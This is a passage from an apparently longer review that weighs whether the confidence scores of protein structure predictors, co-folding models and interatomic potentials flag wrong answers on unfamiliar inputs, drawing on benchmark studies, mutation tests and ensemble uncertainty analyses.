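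It's unclear how common these false warnings are. The survey found 551 predictions with a plausible low-scoring stretch of at least 30 residues, but the Protein Data Bank held a measured structure covering a significant part of that stretch for only 35 of them.

### Small molecules in unfamiliar pockets

Co-folding models have the harder task of predicting where a small molecule sits in a protein and which way round it lies, which drug chemists want to know. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a test set for this called Runs N' Poses, with 2,600 measured complexes of proteins with small molecules. All were released after September 2021, when the training data of the four models they tested ended. They counted a prediction as correct if it placed the molecule within 2 Å of its measured position and reproduced its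 contacts with the protein.

For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data, counting two complexes as similar if their pockets largely coincided and the molecules in them overlapped in shape and chemistry. Each of the four models was right less often as this similarity fell. The errors rarely came from the protein, since about nine in ten predictions arranged the residues around the pocket well. The unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder either. A conventional docking program, which fits a molecule into a given pocket and scores the fit with a physics-based formula, did about as well on them as on the familiar ones when it started from the measured pocket. This is good evidence for premise 3, that errors concentrate on unfamiliar inputs.

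Premise 4 is that the confidence score falls on those inputs. Škrinjar and colleagues tested a different but related question, whether the score can still separate correct from incorrect predictions there. For each model, they chose the ipTM threshold that best separated the two overall. They then drew 250 correct and 250 incorrect predictions from each band of similarity to the training data and applied the threshold to them. It classified between 70 and 90% correctly for Boltz-1, depending on the band, and below 75% in every band for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Protenix. These percentages showed no clear trend with similarity, so the scores separated correct from incorrect predictions about as well on unfamiliar complexes as on familiar ones.

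The best threshold was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix. An ipTM of 0.9 is therefore well above the threshold for Chai-1 but below it for Protenix, even though the two models have very similar designs. Some scores also hardly vary. In *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, a study of proteins bound to short strands of DNA or RNA, Boltz-2 gave nearly every complex an ipTM above 0.8, including several it had predicted poorly.

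### Why a score that works equally well everywhere doesn't protect users

Škrinjar and colleagues balanced their samples so that half the predictions in every band were right. In real use, the share of right predictions falls as the complexes become less familiar, which changes how likely a high-scoring prediction is to be right.

Suppose a threshold accepts 75% of the right answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones, which is slightly better than the results for three of the four models. A user applies it to 1,000 answers to easy problems, of which 80% are right, and 1,000 answers to hard problems, of which 20% are right.

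| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 600 | 150 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 200 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 92% | 43% |
| Right answers rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 150 | 600 |

On the hard problems, most of the accepted answers are wrong, although the score's AUC could be identical in the two columns. The general rule is

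odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The last factor here is 75 ÷ 25 = 3. It turns odds of 4 to 1 into 12 to 1 on the easy problems, and odds of 1 to 4 into 3 to 4 on the hard ones. Reaching 12 to 1 on the hard problems would take a factor of 48, so a score that still accepted 75% of the right answers could accept only about 1.6% of the wrong ones. A score that is only as good on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones therefore isn't enough to keep the user safe. It would have to be much better on the unfamiliar ones, or the user would have to raise the threshold and accept far fewer answers.

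The easy column has a different problem. Of the 350 answers that the threshold rejects, 200 are right, so most warnings are false alarms.

Both situations occur in practice. AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of molecules within 2 Å on PoseBusters, a popular test set that mostly resembles the training data, according to a figure cited in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026). *PRETZEL* (Hong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 285 complexes of proteins with cyclic peptides, which are short protein chains closed into rings. Only 15 to 19% of the predictions came within 2 Å, depending on the model.

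ipTM was of some use on the cyclic peptides. Its correlation with the error was between −0.36 and −0.51, so higher scores did tend to go with smaller errors. But with so few right answers to start from, the threshold in the table would accept more wrong predictions than right ones. ipTM also failed to flag a much cruder error. Between 19 and 42% of the predictions left at least one ring open, which means that the model had drawn a different molecule from the one requested, and ipTM had no significant correlation with whether the rings were closed. A simple program that measures bond lengths would catch this.

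### Turning a score into a probability

In principle, a user can allow for a low share of right answers by converting scores into probabilities. This requires a set of checked predictions to measure how often those with a given score are right. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) did this for complexes of two or more proteins in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. One of their test sets held 62,681 AlphaFold 3 predictions for 1,257 antibody-target complexes. They graded how well each prediction reproduced the contact between the proteins against three standards, acceptable, medium and high quality.

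ipTM ranked these predictions very well, with an AUC of about 0.93 at every standard. As a probability, it was far too optimistic. At the medium standard, the average gap between ipTM and the actual success rate was 19 percentage points, and at the high standard it was 33. The researchers then used earlier complexes to fit a curve from ipTM to the success rate. On the test set, the curve reduced both gaps to just over one point without changing the ranking, apart from some ties.

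However, a curve fitted to checked answers from one population can make confidence scores less accurate in another. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted such a curve on a general collection of protein complexes and applied it to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database. ipTM still ranked these well, with an AUC of about 0.88. But at the medium standard, the curve's probabilities were off by 16 points on average, compared with 9 for plain ipTM. At the high standard, the curve reduced the average error from 31 points to 8.

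The remedy is to collect checked answers from the new population. About 30 complexes were enough to give better-calibrated probabilities than plain ipTM at the acceptable and medium standards, and fewer were enough at the high standard. A laboratory that already has 30 measured structures of the right kind can do this easily, but people often use a structure predictor because they have no such measurements. Measured examples are also scarcest for the most unfamiliar proteins.

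### Agreement among repeated runs

Co-folding models start from random noise, so repeated runs on the same input can give different answers. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement among the runs predicts accuracy better than the model's own confidence score does. The study uses predictions from seven models for the Runs N' Poses complexes, grouped into 13,396 sets of 25 predictions of the same complex by the same model.

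Many users run a model several times and keep the highest-scoring prediction, but this turned out to help very little. The prediction with the highest ipTM was right in 60.4% of sets, compared with 58.6% for one chosen at random. In about three quarters of the sets, the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong, so the choice couldn't matter. In the mixed sets, choosing by ipTM raised the success rate only from 54.3% to 61.4%. For antibodies, Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson similarly found in *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* that more runs make at least one good prediction more likely, but that identifying it remains a crucial bottleneck.

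The more useful question is whether to trust a set at all. For this, Broster and colleagues devised the CORE Score. For each of the 25 predictions, the program finds the three others that place the molecule most similarly and records the three distances, counting any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å. Then

CORE Score = 1 − (average of all these distances ÷ 2 Å)

The CORE Score averages the contributions of all the predictions, so it is close to 1 when nearly every run gives nearly the same answer. If a prediction's three nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 Å away, their average distance is 0.4 Å and the prediction contributes 0.8. A prediction with no neighbour within 2 Å contributes 0.

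After discarding physically impossible predictions, the researchers tested how well each measure could tell whether the top-ranked prediction in a set was right:

| | AUC | Right answers in the highest-scoring tenth | Right answers in the lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ipTM | 0.757 | 92.1% | 27.3% |
| CORE Score | 0.866 | 96.1% | 5.8% |

The two measures differ most among the predictions they rank lowest. More than a quarter of those ipTM ranked lowest were right, so a user who discarded them would have lost many good answers. Both measures do well in the top tenth, but the error rate is 3.9% with the CORE Score and 7.9% with ipTM. The particular formula isn't essential, since the plain average distance between the 25 predictions had an AUC of 0.848.

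Agreement among predictions also helped distinguish right from wrong predictions for unfamiliar complexes. For complexes less than 50% similar to anything in the training data, the typical distance between predictions was 0.24 Å in sets where every prediction was right and 1.78 Å in sets where every prediction was wrong. In the 205 sets with a very high CORE Score and low similarity, 82% of the top-ranked predictions were right, compared with 31% in the 212 sets with a low CORE Score and high similarity. The model's behavior on an input can thus be a better guide to accuracy than the input's similarity to the training data.

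All the runs can still converge on the same wrong answer. When all 25 predictions were within 0.5 Å of one another, an average of 93% were right. The other 7% were wrong despite the agreement, and further runs of the same model are unlikely to reveal those errors. We also can't assume that agreement works this well for other narrow tools, since it was a much weaker guide to accuracy for the interatomic potentials that Mehdi and colleagues tested.

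These results weaken the argument for tool AI in one respect, because the better warning isn't self-reported. The built-in score also leaves out information that the model contains. In *CONFIDE*, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) studied molecular glues, small molecules that make two proteins stick together. pLDDT had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the error on these complexes. Combining it with a measure of how the model's internal activations change while it builds the structure raised the correlation to 0.73.

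### A favourable case

The scores did fairly well on Mac1, a part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein that drug developers hope to block. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on the 489 structures of small molecules bound to Mac1 that were clear enough to serve as a reference. The team had measured these structures during a drug discovery project and had not published them, so none could have been in the training data.

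AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. Each co-folding model's confidence scores distinguished correct from incorrect placements with an AUC of about 0.75. Neither placement accuracy nor the performance of the scores depended strongly on how closely a molecule resembled those in the training data. If 70% of all placements are correct, about 88% of those accepted using a threshold like the one in the earlier example would be correct.

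Some predictions with high scores were still wrong. All the models misplaced a flexible molecule called AVI-4225, for which AlphaFold 3 gave a pLDDT of 86 and Chai-1 an ipTM of 0.91. Checking a prediction against a similar model may not help in such cases. Across the molecules, the errors of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and the docking program, which works on different principles.

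AlphaFold 3 also largely missed changes in the protein's shape. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop of Mac1 had moved by about 8 Å to an open position, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. In 19 others, part of the backbone had flipped. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of those flips and another 8 that had not happened. It still often placed the molecule correctly, so a high score for the placement could be justified and yet mislead someone who wanted to know how the protein responds to the molecule.

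Kim and colleagues then tried to pick out the molecules that bind at all. They used 2,340 compounds that other projects had selected with a docking program and tested in the laboratory against three other proteins. Between 19 and 40% of the compounds bound, depending on the protein. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT for the molecule separated binders from non-binders with AUCs of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.46, so on one protein it did slightly worse than guessing. The docking program's score reached 0.71 to 0.79, though it had an advantage because the program had chosen the compounds. Boltz-2's separate estimate of how strongly a molecule binds, which its developers trained for this purpose, reached 0.68 to 0.84.

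The scores also gave useful warnings for G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of cell-membrane proteins and a major class of drug targets. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work for Schrödinger, a company that sells physics-based modelling software, tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of these receptors. The top-ranked prediction was within 2.5 Å of the measured structure in only 37% of cases, but when ipTM was above 0.95, more than 75% of the predictions were right. Some of the molecules bind outside the receptor's main pocket, and the model often wrongly placed them inside it. In those cases, ipTM was consistently below 0.80. This is the behaviour premise 4 describes, and this type of error matters a great deal to drug chemists.

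### Why the studies disagree about novelty

Škrinjar and colleagues found that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data, while Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found little or no dependence. The most likely explanation is that they measured similarity differently. The measure for Mac1 was how much of its chemical structure a molecule shares with one in the training data. The measures for the receptors were protein sequence similarity and, separately, similarity between the molecules. None of these accounts for how the molecule sits in its pocket, which is central to the measure for Runs N' Poses. Two molecules with quite different structures can fill the same pocket in much the same way, so a model trained on one has a good precedent for the other.

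The training data probably contained many such precedents for Mac1, since up to 326 earlier molecules from the same project were in public databases before the training cutoff. The new molecules all bind at the same site, and most belong to just four chemical groups. A molecule could therefore look new to a chemist but bind in a position that the training data already covered. The study shows that the scores work reasonably well when a project moves on to new molecules for a well-studied protein. Many drug projects do this, so the result has practical value, but it provides little evidence about how the scores would perform on a new protein with a new kind of pocket.

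The confidence scores performed about equally well on Runs N' Poses, where ipTM had an average AUC of 0.757, and on Mac1, where AUCs were around 0.75. The AUC can be much higher for contacts between two proteins, as it was for the antibody complexes (0.93). Users also need to know how often predictions are right, which ranged from under 20% of the time for cyclic peptides to about 70% for Mac1.

### What measured structures leave out

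These comparisons cover only structures that researchers have measured. According to *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, proteins that fold stably and behave well in experiments tend to be the ones that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. The share of correct predictions is therefore probably higher in the test sets than among the millions of predictions that nobody can check. However, AlphaFold does give low scores to much of what the test sets lack, such as regions with no fixed shape.

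Test sets of measured complexes also contain only molecules that bind to each other. A co-folding model places a molecule in a protein whether or not the two would bind, and if they wouldn't, every placement is wrong. Sagadinov and colleagues had to leave out 367 control cases (single proteins and pairs that don't interact) from one of their data sources because they had no measured complexes to compare the predictions with. The three laboratory screens included many non-binders, and AlphaFold 3's score barely separated them from the binders.

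Some inputs don't correspond to a real protein. Genome databases contain sequences that software has wrongly identified as proteins, and AntiFam is a collection of them. *Folding the unfoldable 2* reports the scores that three models gave to these sequences. For those of up to 50 residues, the average pLDDT was 56 from ESMFold, a model developed at Meta, 71 from AlphaFold 2 and 81 from AlphaFold 3. A user applying the customary cutoff of 70 would accept a typical AlphaFold 3 prediction for one of these short sequences, even though it isn't a real protein.

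## Tests that deliberately leave the training data

Unfamiliar inputs turn up only by chance in collections of measured structures. A more direct test of premise 4 is to take an input that a model handles well and change it until the old answer should no longer hold. The answer should then change, or the confidence score should fall.

### Binding pockets that should no longer bind

Masters and colleagues tested four models on CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, with ATP, a small, negatively charged molecule, bound in its pocket. This complex was in all four models' training data. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its measured position, and the least accurate model, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, placed it within 2.2 Å. The researchers then replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP. In one version, they changed all 11 to glycine, which has no side chain to hold ATP. In another, they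 changed them to phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling ring takes up the space. In the third, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

With the stripped pocket, all four models kept ATP in much the same position, although the positively charged residues that had anchored it were gone. With the packed pocket, ATP moved in some predictions, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside, and several structures had overlapping atoms. With the inverted pocket, ATP again stayed in its original site. Memorization of this one complex can't fully explain these results, because they were similar for another enzyme, MEK1, whose complex with an inhibitor was absent from the training data. Three of the four models kept the inhibitor in nearly the same place throughout, and the fourth had misplaced it from the start.

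The researchers then made the same alterations to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78% of the molecules within 2 Å of their measured position when the pocket was intact. After the alterations, it still placed 42 to 52% within that distance, depending on the type of alteration. This share was much the same at other confidence levels, so a high score didn't indicate whether a prediction had responded to the change. The protein's family, the number of related training examples, and the molecule's size and polarity didn't indicate this either.

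Those percentages describe the molecule's predicted position, while premise 4 is about the confidence score. If most altered complexes had scored below 80, users would have had a warning even where the predicted position didn't change. Masters and colleagues conclude that the models can produce physically implausible structures "with considerable confidence", but we need to know how far scores fall as an input changes to judge how useful they are as a warning.

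We have good reason to expect only a small fall in the score. Besides the protein's sequence, most co-folding models use related sequences retrieved from databases, and often known structures as templates. Masters and colleagues point out that a protein with a handful of changed residues will very likely retrieve the same relatives and templates as the original, so much of the model's input stays the same. The network that computes the score works from activations based on that input, so its output probably changes little too.

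### Proteins with many mutations

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tracked the score as they altered 200 proteins released after AlphaFold 3's training data ended. They replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 and finally 70% of the residues in each protein. They chose substitutions that should do the most damage, such as a large polar residue in place of a small water-repelling one, and concentrated them near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core. In a separate series, they deleted up to 10% of the residues, which usually does more harm than replacing them.

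Each prediction was compared with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original protein by TM-score, which measures similarity from 0 to 1. Structures that score at least 0.5 are conventionally considered to have the same overall fold. With 40% of their residues replaced, single-chain proteins on average still kept the fold predicted for the original, as did more than 40% of the complexes.

The confidence measure here was AlphaFold 3's ranking score, which combines ipTM with a similar score for the whole structure and a penalty for overlapping atoms. Users commonly treat 0.6 as the threshold for high confidence.

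| Change to the protein | Mean ranking score |
|---|---|
| 5% of residues replaced | 0.73 |
| 20% of residues replaced | 0.62 |
| 1% of residues deleted | 0.76 |
| 3% of residues deleted | 0.68 |
| 5% of residues deleted | 0.60 |
| 10% of residues deleted | 0.48 |

The score moves in the direction premise 4 requires, but slowly. When a fifth of the protein was replaced with residues chosen to disrupt it, the mean score was still above the customary threshold. It fell into the low-confidence range only when 40% was replaced.

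*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, the version of the study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, also stresses in its abstract that confidence selected the most accurate structure at most 35% of the time. That figure comes from 100 of the unaltered proteins, not from the mutants. Feldman and colleagues had AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 produce five structures each for every protein, and checked whether the top-ranked one was closest to the measured structure. AlphaFold 3 succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random. The five candidates were usually almost equally good, so a wrong choice by AlphaFold 3 lowered the TM-score by only about 0.01 on average, and by 0.17 at worst. The ranking score was much more informative for comparing predictions between proteins, which is the comparison a user needs when deciding whether to rely on a prediction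 at all. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes.

To see what the score tracks, Feldman and colleagues also found, for each of the 200 proteins, the most similar structure that was public before the training cutoff. Among single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3's ranking score correlated with how closely the two structures matched (0.39), but hardly at all with how much of their sequence the two proteins shared (0.03). The researchers think this suggests that the score reflects the availability of a template more than the quality of the prediction.

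That reading is harsher than the numbers justify. Premise 4 requires a lower score on unfamiliar inputs, and a score that falls when no similar fold is on record meets that requirement. The problem arises when the fold is familiar but the sequence has changed in a way that should disrupt it, because the model has a good template for a structure that the protein may no longer adopt.

### Whether anyone knows the right answer

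An obvious objection to both studies is that nobody measured the altered molecules. ATP may still bind to the stripped pocket, and some of the mutated proteins may keep their fold. If so, the models were right and their confidence was justified.

Masters and colleagues addressed this with funnel metadynamics, a simulation method based on physical forces. It drives a molecule in and out of a pocket many times to estimate how likely the molecule is to be bound. They applied it to CDK2 and to an enzyme that binds glucose. To the glucose, they added methyl groups (one carbon atom and three hydrogens each) one after another, which blocks the contacts that hold it.

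| | Probability of being bound |
|---|---|
| ATP in the unaltered CDK2 pocket | 61% |
| ATP in the stripped pocket | 42% |
| ATP in the packed or inverted pocket | 0% |
| Unaltered glucose | 91% |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 6% |
| Glucose with three or more methyl groups | 0% |

The simulations support the criticism of the models for the packed and inverted pockets, but much less for the stripped one, where ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. In the glucose test, Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the pocket once it had one methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but that molecule was bound 81% of the time in the simulation, so chemical intuition about the effect of a change is evidently not reliable enough to serve as the correct answer.

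Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measurements of their mutants. Natural proteins can differ in most of their residues and still share a fold, so there is a serious objection that the mutants may have kept their original folds too. They reply that evolution filters out natural changes that are incompatible with the fold, whereas they chose changes that should disrupt it. They also argue that tolerance to mutation is very unlikely to explain the same result across 200 proteins at mutation levels of 20% and above. In a further test, they took 15 proteins that laboratories have shown to switch between folds and mutated the regions known to cause the switch. AlphaFold 3 again mostly predicted the original fold. This test is more persuasive, although these particular mutants were not measured either.

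Single mutations avoid the problem, because the Protein Data Bank holds many proteins in both original and mutated form. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, collected 6,967 such pairs. They required at least five crystal structures of each original protein, so that they could tell the effect of a mutation from ordinary variation between crystals:

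deformation = average change from original to mutant ÷ average change between two structures of the original

The change here is in the distances between a residue and its neighbours. For most mutations, the ratio at the mutated residue was close to 1, meaning the mutation had no detectable effect. A model that ignored every mutation would therefore be right most of the time, and so would a score that stayed high.

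AlphaFold 3 failed on the minority of mutations that do matter. Its predicted deformation had a correlation of about 0.55 with the measured one over all pairs, but only about 0.2 among mutations with large effects. A simple physical quantity, the change in how much of the local surface is exposed to water, kept its correlation of about 0.6 among the large deformations. AlphaFold 3's drop is therefore not mainly due to the sample's narrower range, which often shrinks correlations. (The physical quantity can't replace AlphaFold 3, since computing it requires the mutant's structure.) The results were consistent for 181 mutants that were new since the training cutoff. Biologists can thus trust AlphaFold 3 least on the mutations that greatly change a protein's structure.

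Researchers have also measured how strongly many mutated antibodies bind. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025), the average rank correlation between AlphaFold 3's ipTM and measured binding strength was −0.02, and for Boltz-2 it was 0.13. A user therefore can't take a steady ipTM as a sign that a mutation left binding intact. This doesn't mean the scores fail at their intended purpose, since they aren't meant to estimate binding strength.

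*Benchmarking TCR–pMHC structure prediction* is more encouraging about pLDDT. It covers T-cell receptors, the proteins that immune cells use to recognise fragments of viruses and other invaders. For mutations with a measured effect on binding, the pLDDT of the receptor's main contact loop moved in the right direction more reliably than ipTM or the ranking score. But the evidence is thin. This pLDDT rose for five of the eight mutations that strengthened binding, and random guessing would get at least five right more than a third of the time.

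### A fall that the user can't see

In *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and newer models on 88 antibody-target complexes. They identified the residues that contribute most to the contact, on either the antibody or the target, and replaced two, three or five of them with dissimilar ones. Separately, they paired each antibody with five unrelated targets, chosen so that binding was very unlikely.

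| | Mutated contact | Unrelated target |
|---|---|---|
| Median fall in ipTM, by model | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Share below the cutoff for high accuracy, by model | 83 to 93% (antibody mutated) | 94 to 98% |

This is some of the best evidence for premise 4. Scores from all five models generally fell after both kinds of change, and most of the altered pairs ended up below the cutoff. But the cutoff was so strict that only 15 of the 88 unaltered complexes cleared it in all five models. Many of the mutants would therefore have been below it even if the mutations had not affected the score.

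The size of the fall also matters less to a user than to an experimenter. Ramon and colleagues could see that a score had fallen because they had the original complex for comparison, but someone screening new antibodies has only one score for each. If a mutation lowers ipTM from 0.95 to 0.85, the score is still above 0.78, the cutoff that worked best for AlphaFold 3, and the screener can't tell that it was ever higher. In 19 to 31% of cases, depending on the model and on which partner carried the mutations, the score didn't fall at all.

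OpenDDE was the most accurate model, but its score gave the weakest warning. It got 64% of the unaltered complexes right, against 53.5% for AlphaFold 3. However, 17% of its antibody mutants passed the cutoff, and 24% did when only two residues had changed. Ramon and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenDDE, unlike the other models, was rewarded in training for surfaces that fit together well, and a predicted contact can keep its good fit after mutations have removed the attractions that held it together. If they are right, training that improves a model's answers can also make its score less useful as a warning.

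Which score the user looks at matters too. In *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, Vogt, Roßberg and colleagues (2026) tested models on nanobodies, small antibody fragments derived from those of camels and llamas. They replaced all the binding loops of 28 nanobodies with alanine, a small residue, which turned about a quarter of each sequence into nonsense. Local scores such as pLDDT were best at detecting these sequences, and AlphaFold 3 detected them significantly better than the other three models. Different scores were better at finding a nanobody's true partner among 17 possible targets, and none was best at both tasks. An average over a whole chain can easily hide a ruined loop, much as shapeless chain ends can hide a good contact. Premise 4 may therefore hold for one score and fail for another score reported for the same prediction.

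### Ensembles and the errors they share

The objection about unmeasured answers mostly does not apply to interatomic potentials, because researchers can invent any arrangement of atoms and run the quantum-mechanical calculation that the potential is meant to imitate. The calculation approximates nature, but its result is the correct answer to test the potential against.

Most tests of this kind use ensembles. If S models give the answers y₁ to y_S, with mean μ, the ensemble variance is

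σ² = [(y₁ − μ)² + (y₂ − μ)² + … + (y_S − μ)²] / (S − 1)

and its square root σ is the reported uncertainty. A little algebra reveals what this leaves out. Write each answer as the truth t, plus an error b that all the models share, plus the model's own deviation e:

y = t + b + e

The mean is then t + b + ē, where ē is the average deviation. Subtracting this mean from any one answer leaves e − ē. The shared error b cancels, so σ is the same whether b is zero or 10 electronvolts. Averaging over many models also makes ē small, so b is most of the error left in the ensemble's answer.

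Models trained on the same data share errors because they have the same gaps. If they also have the same design, they describe atoms by the same features and tend to fill a gap in the same way, or to be misspecified in the same way. Training each model on a different random sample helps less than one might expect. Kurniawan and colleagues point out that training sets often include successive snapshots from one simulation, which are nearly identical. A sample that lacks one snapshot probably includes the one before or after it. The researchers think this is why the resampled ensemble in their study was overconfident even on ordinary test data.

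Overconfident ensembles were a known problem by then. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attempts with general-purpose potentials, which cover most of the periodic table. One ensemble detected some unfamiliar structures but systematically underestimated the errors. Another, MatterSim, also underestimated them, using five models of identical design with different random starting values.

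### Uncertainty that stops growing

Kurniawan and colleagues found a problem that is harder to correct than an ensemble understating every error by the same factor. They trained their four kinds of ensemble on diamond, graphite and graphene, a single sheet of carbon atoms. On held-out data of the same sort, the uncertainty was about the right size for most of the ensembles, though it mostly ranked individual errors poorly. They then squeezed and stretched perfect crystals of each material, by up to 10% for diamond and 20% for the other two, and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones.

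As a crystal moved away from the training data, the uncertainty at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error continued to grow. This happened in all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials. For diamond, most of the correct energies lay outside the predicted range, and the predicted energy curve flattened under stretching when it should have risen.

A low uncertainty can therefore mean either that the input is close to the training data or that it is so far away that the models no longer disagree. A reliance rule that accepts low-uncertainty answers would accept both. This failure is more basic than poor calibration, because the score has stopped increasing with the error and no choice of threshold can fix that.

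The cause is unclear. Each unit in these networks has a limited output range, so extreme inputs might push all the models to the same limits. Kurniawan and colleagues checked this for graphene and found the outputs at their limits under extreme compression, but they found the same near the crystal's normal spacing, where the predictions were good. Switching off a larger random part of the network on each run widened the uncertainty for stretched diamond but barely changed it for compressed diamond. With 80% switched off, the network could no longer learn the energy curve.

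### Tests that only seem to leave the training data

Kurniawan and colleagues counted all the crystal calculations as tests outside the training data, because they concern properties that the models had not been trained to predict. To see where the inputs lay, they reduced the description of each atom's surroundings to two numbers, which kept 98% of the variation in the training set, and plotted the test crystals alongside the training examples. Graphite and graphene near their normal spacing fell among the training examples. There the models were interpolating between known cases, and this was also where the energies were accurate and the uncertainty could be trusted. The perfect diamond crystals hardly overlapped with the training data, even though the training set included 759 diamond structures.

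The label on a test is therefore a poor guide to how unfamiliar its inputs are. Predicting a new property of graphene involved inputs close to the training data, but predicting diamond did not, even though diamond was in the training set by name. A score may pass a test described as out-of-distribution because the inputs never left the region covered by the training data. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that, in such tests, agreement within an ensemble is a reliable guide to accuracy only when the model is interpolating.

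The same doubt applies to proteins. Feldman and colleagues called half their proteins novel because each shared less than 30% of its sequence with any protein in the training data. AlphaFold 3 responded to mutations in these proteins no differently than in the rest. One plausible reason is that new sequences often have folds that are already in the training data, and the confidence score followed the match in structure. Sequence novelty was the wrong measure, much as novelty of the small molecule had been for Mac1. Good results on "unseen" proteins are still useful, since most proteins that biologists study resemble known ones, but these results are weaker evidence for premise 4 than the label implies.

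### When the training data are mixed

Developers usually derive the threshold for unfamiliarity from the training set. In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how much the results then depend on what that set contains. They trained potentials for tungsten and tested them on structures with complicated defects, such as the boundaries between crystal grains. Alongside ensembles, they tried D-optimality, which needs only one model and checks whether a new input lies outside the range spanned by the most distinctive training examples.

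When the training set was a fairly uniform collection of slightly deformed crystals and simple defects, both methods worked adequately. D-optimality missed less than 1% of the test structures. The ensemble missed about 33% when it used disagreement among its energy predictions, and about 16% when it used disagreement among its force predictions. More accurate potentials also made unfamiliar structures easier to detect, because their errors on familiar structures were small enough for the two to be distinguished.

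The researchers then trained on 30 deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten surrounded by vacuum. Every test structure now contained something absent from both training groups. The ensemble flagged 0.076% of these structures, and D-optimality flagged 75.4%.

The ensemble's uncertainty still correlated strongly with the error, but the threshold failed. The deformed crystals were very easy for the potential to predict, while the spheres, with all their surface atoms, were much harder. A single threshold had to be high enough to accept the spheres as familiar, so it also accepted nearly everything else. The ensemble would have looked good in a study that reported only the correlation, but a user who applied the threshold would have received almost no warnings.

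Some of the missed warnings were harmless. Shuang and colleagues found that the errors in the test set formed two groups, one around 0.0001 electronvolts per ångström and the other around 0.1, and the errors in the first group are too small to need a warning. A structure can be new as a whole and still consist mostly of atoms in ordinary surroundings. But the threshold also missed atoms in the second group. Shuang and colleagues therefore sorted the training data into clusters of similar structures and applied D-optimality within each cluster, which detected substantially more of the new surroundings. The same problem can affect potentials for materials other than tungsten, because developers keep adding varied examples to their training sets to make potentials more general, and each addition can make a single threshold less sensitive.

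### Models built differently

If models of one design share their mistakes, a natural remedy is to combine models of different designs. Training a large general-purpose potential is very expensive, but research groups and companies have already released more than twenty. Liu, Wei and colleagues ranked them by accuracy and combined the best eleven. For each structure, they took the average of the predicted forces and found each model's largest deviation d from that average on any single atom. The uncertainty is

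U = √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + … + w₁₁d₁₁²)

where the weights w add up to 1 and are larger for models with smaller typical errors. Without the weights, the less accurate models would add noise.

They tested this on more than a million structures of inorganic materials. The rank correlation between U and the true error in the forces was 0.87, and U was close to the size of the error without any correction. The correlation stayed high on other collections. It was 0.82 for a mixed group of materials, 0.88 for a set of inorganic compounds, and 0.92 for a set made up of metals and their alloys. These correlations are far above the 0.23 that Mehdi and colleagues found for four potentials on molecules. Part of the difference may be that the errors here varied by a factor of 100,000 or more, and a score can rank errors of such different sizes correctly without being precise.

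One of the potentials, Orb, has a built-in confidence score, so U can be compared with a truly self-reported score. On the same million structures, the rank correlation for Orb's score was also 0.87. But at a single level of Orb's confidence, the actual error could vary by a factor of 100, and some predictions with moderate confidence had errors above 10 electronvolts per ångström, large enough to ruin a simulation. A reliance rule based on U could accept about 80% of structures while keeping the typical force error below 0.06, whereas a rule based on Orb's score could accept only about 40%. This comparison is a little unfair to Orb's score, because the 80% figure is for the average answer of eleven models and the 40% figure is for Orb's answers alone. Even so, the two scores differed greatly in whether they flagged the worst errors, despite having identical rank correlations.

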